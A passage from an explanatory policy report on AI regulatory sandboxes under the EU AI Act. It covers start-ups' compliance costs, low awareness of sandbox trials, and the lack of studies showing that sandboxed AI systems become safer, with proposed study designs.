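DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, tested the draft AI Act with start-ups and SMEs. Its report, *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), found that participants supported regulation and wanted clear standards, but had significant concerns about the cost of compliance. Many expected to need more than 12 months to comply after the technical standards were ready. The association lobbies for the industry, so it has a reason to emphasise the burden, but if the estimate is roughly right, a six-month sandbox project would cover only part of the work.

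One founder told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, "We don't have any lawyers in the company. We're just eight people." The technical lead of Deale, a financial technology company with a team of 30, said that developing AI models and connecting them to its platform was hard enough without the regulation. Justo Hidalgo of Adigital, a Spanish trade body, expected the sandbox to be expensive and take months, and suggested a government subsidy.

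These complaints about the burden of taking part fit the previous section's argument about fixed costs, but they don't show how many companies decided against applying. Deale applied despite the burden, so its experience is weak evidence about the companies that didn't.

Lack of awareness may be a separate problem. Regulators in the cross-border trial reported that some firms didn't take part because they hadn't heard of it or had missed the deadline. The regulators had advertised on social media, at events and on their own websites, channels that mostly reach companies that already follow regulators. A company with a compliance officer would be more likely to see the announcements than one with eight employees and no lawyer.

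### What nobody has measured

No study has measured whether AI systems that go through a sandbox become safer than comparable systems that don't. The financial studies measured funding, survival, patents and growth. An AI company could do well on all of these even if its product leaked personal data.

The tests inside sandboxes don't answer the question either, because a company outside might have found and fixed the same weaknesses.

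Companies that enter a sandbox may already be stronger than those that don't, and a fair comparison would need to account for this. Spain's published scores provide a possible comparison group, the eight systems that passed every threshold but lost places to others in their sector. An independent team could run the same hidden tests on these and the 12 accepted systems, then compare how many serious faults it found in each group.

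Such a study would be worthwhile, but 20 systems are too few for a firm answer. Suppose 40% of systems outside a sandbox have a serious fault, and taking part halves that to 20%. Researchers would need around 80 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. Spain's sandbox and both phases of the Airlock accepted 24 in total. The EU's national sandboxes could together provide enough if they agreed on common tests from the start.

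Outside evaluators could also begin to collect this kind of evidence. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes the state's new pilots, which range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Evaluators who examined only the products in the pilots could find out whether those products were safe enough, but not whether the sandbox had made them safer.

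Nobody has systematically followed rejected applicants either. The FCA turned away 257 firms in the first five rounds. Some may have launched anyway, given up, or found better advice elsewhere. Rejection could also have made it harder for them to raise money, if investors knew about it.

This gap also affects the estimates of what participants gain. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison group may include rejected firms, because they had no list of them. If rejection hurt those firms, the estimates would overstate the benefit of getting in.

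The FCA could investigate this without publishing any names, since it knows who applied and can look up which firms still exist. Operators of AI sandboxes could collect enough information by asking every applicant, when it applies and again a year later, how many staff it has, how much money it has raised, whether it employs its own testers, and what happened to the product. In Spain, a researcher could already start with the 29 refused systems, because their names are public.
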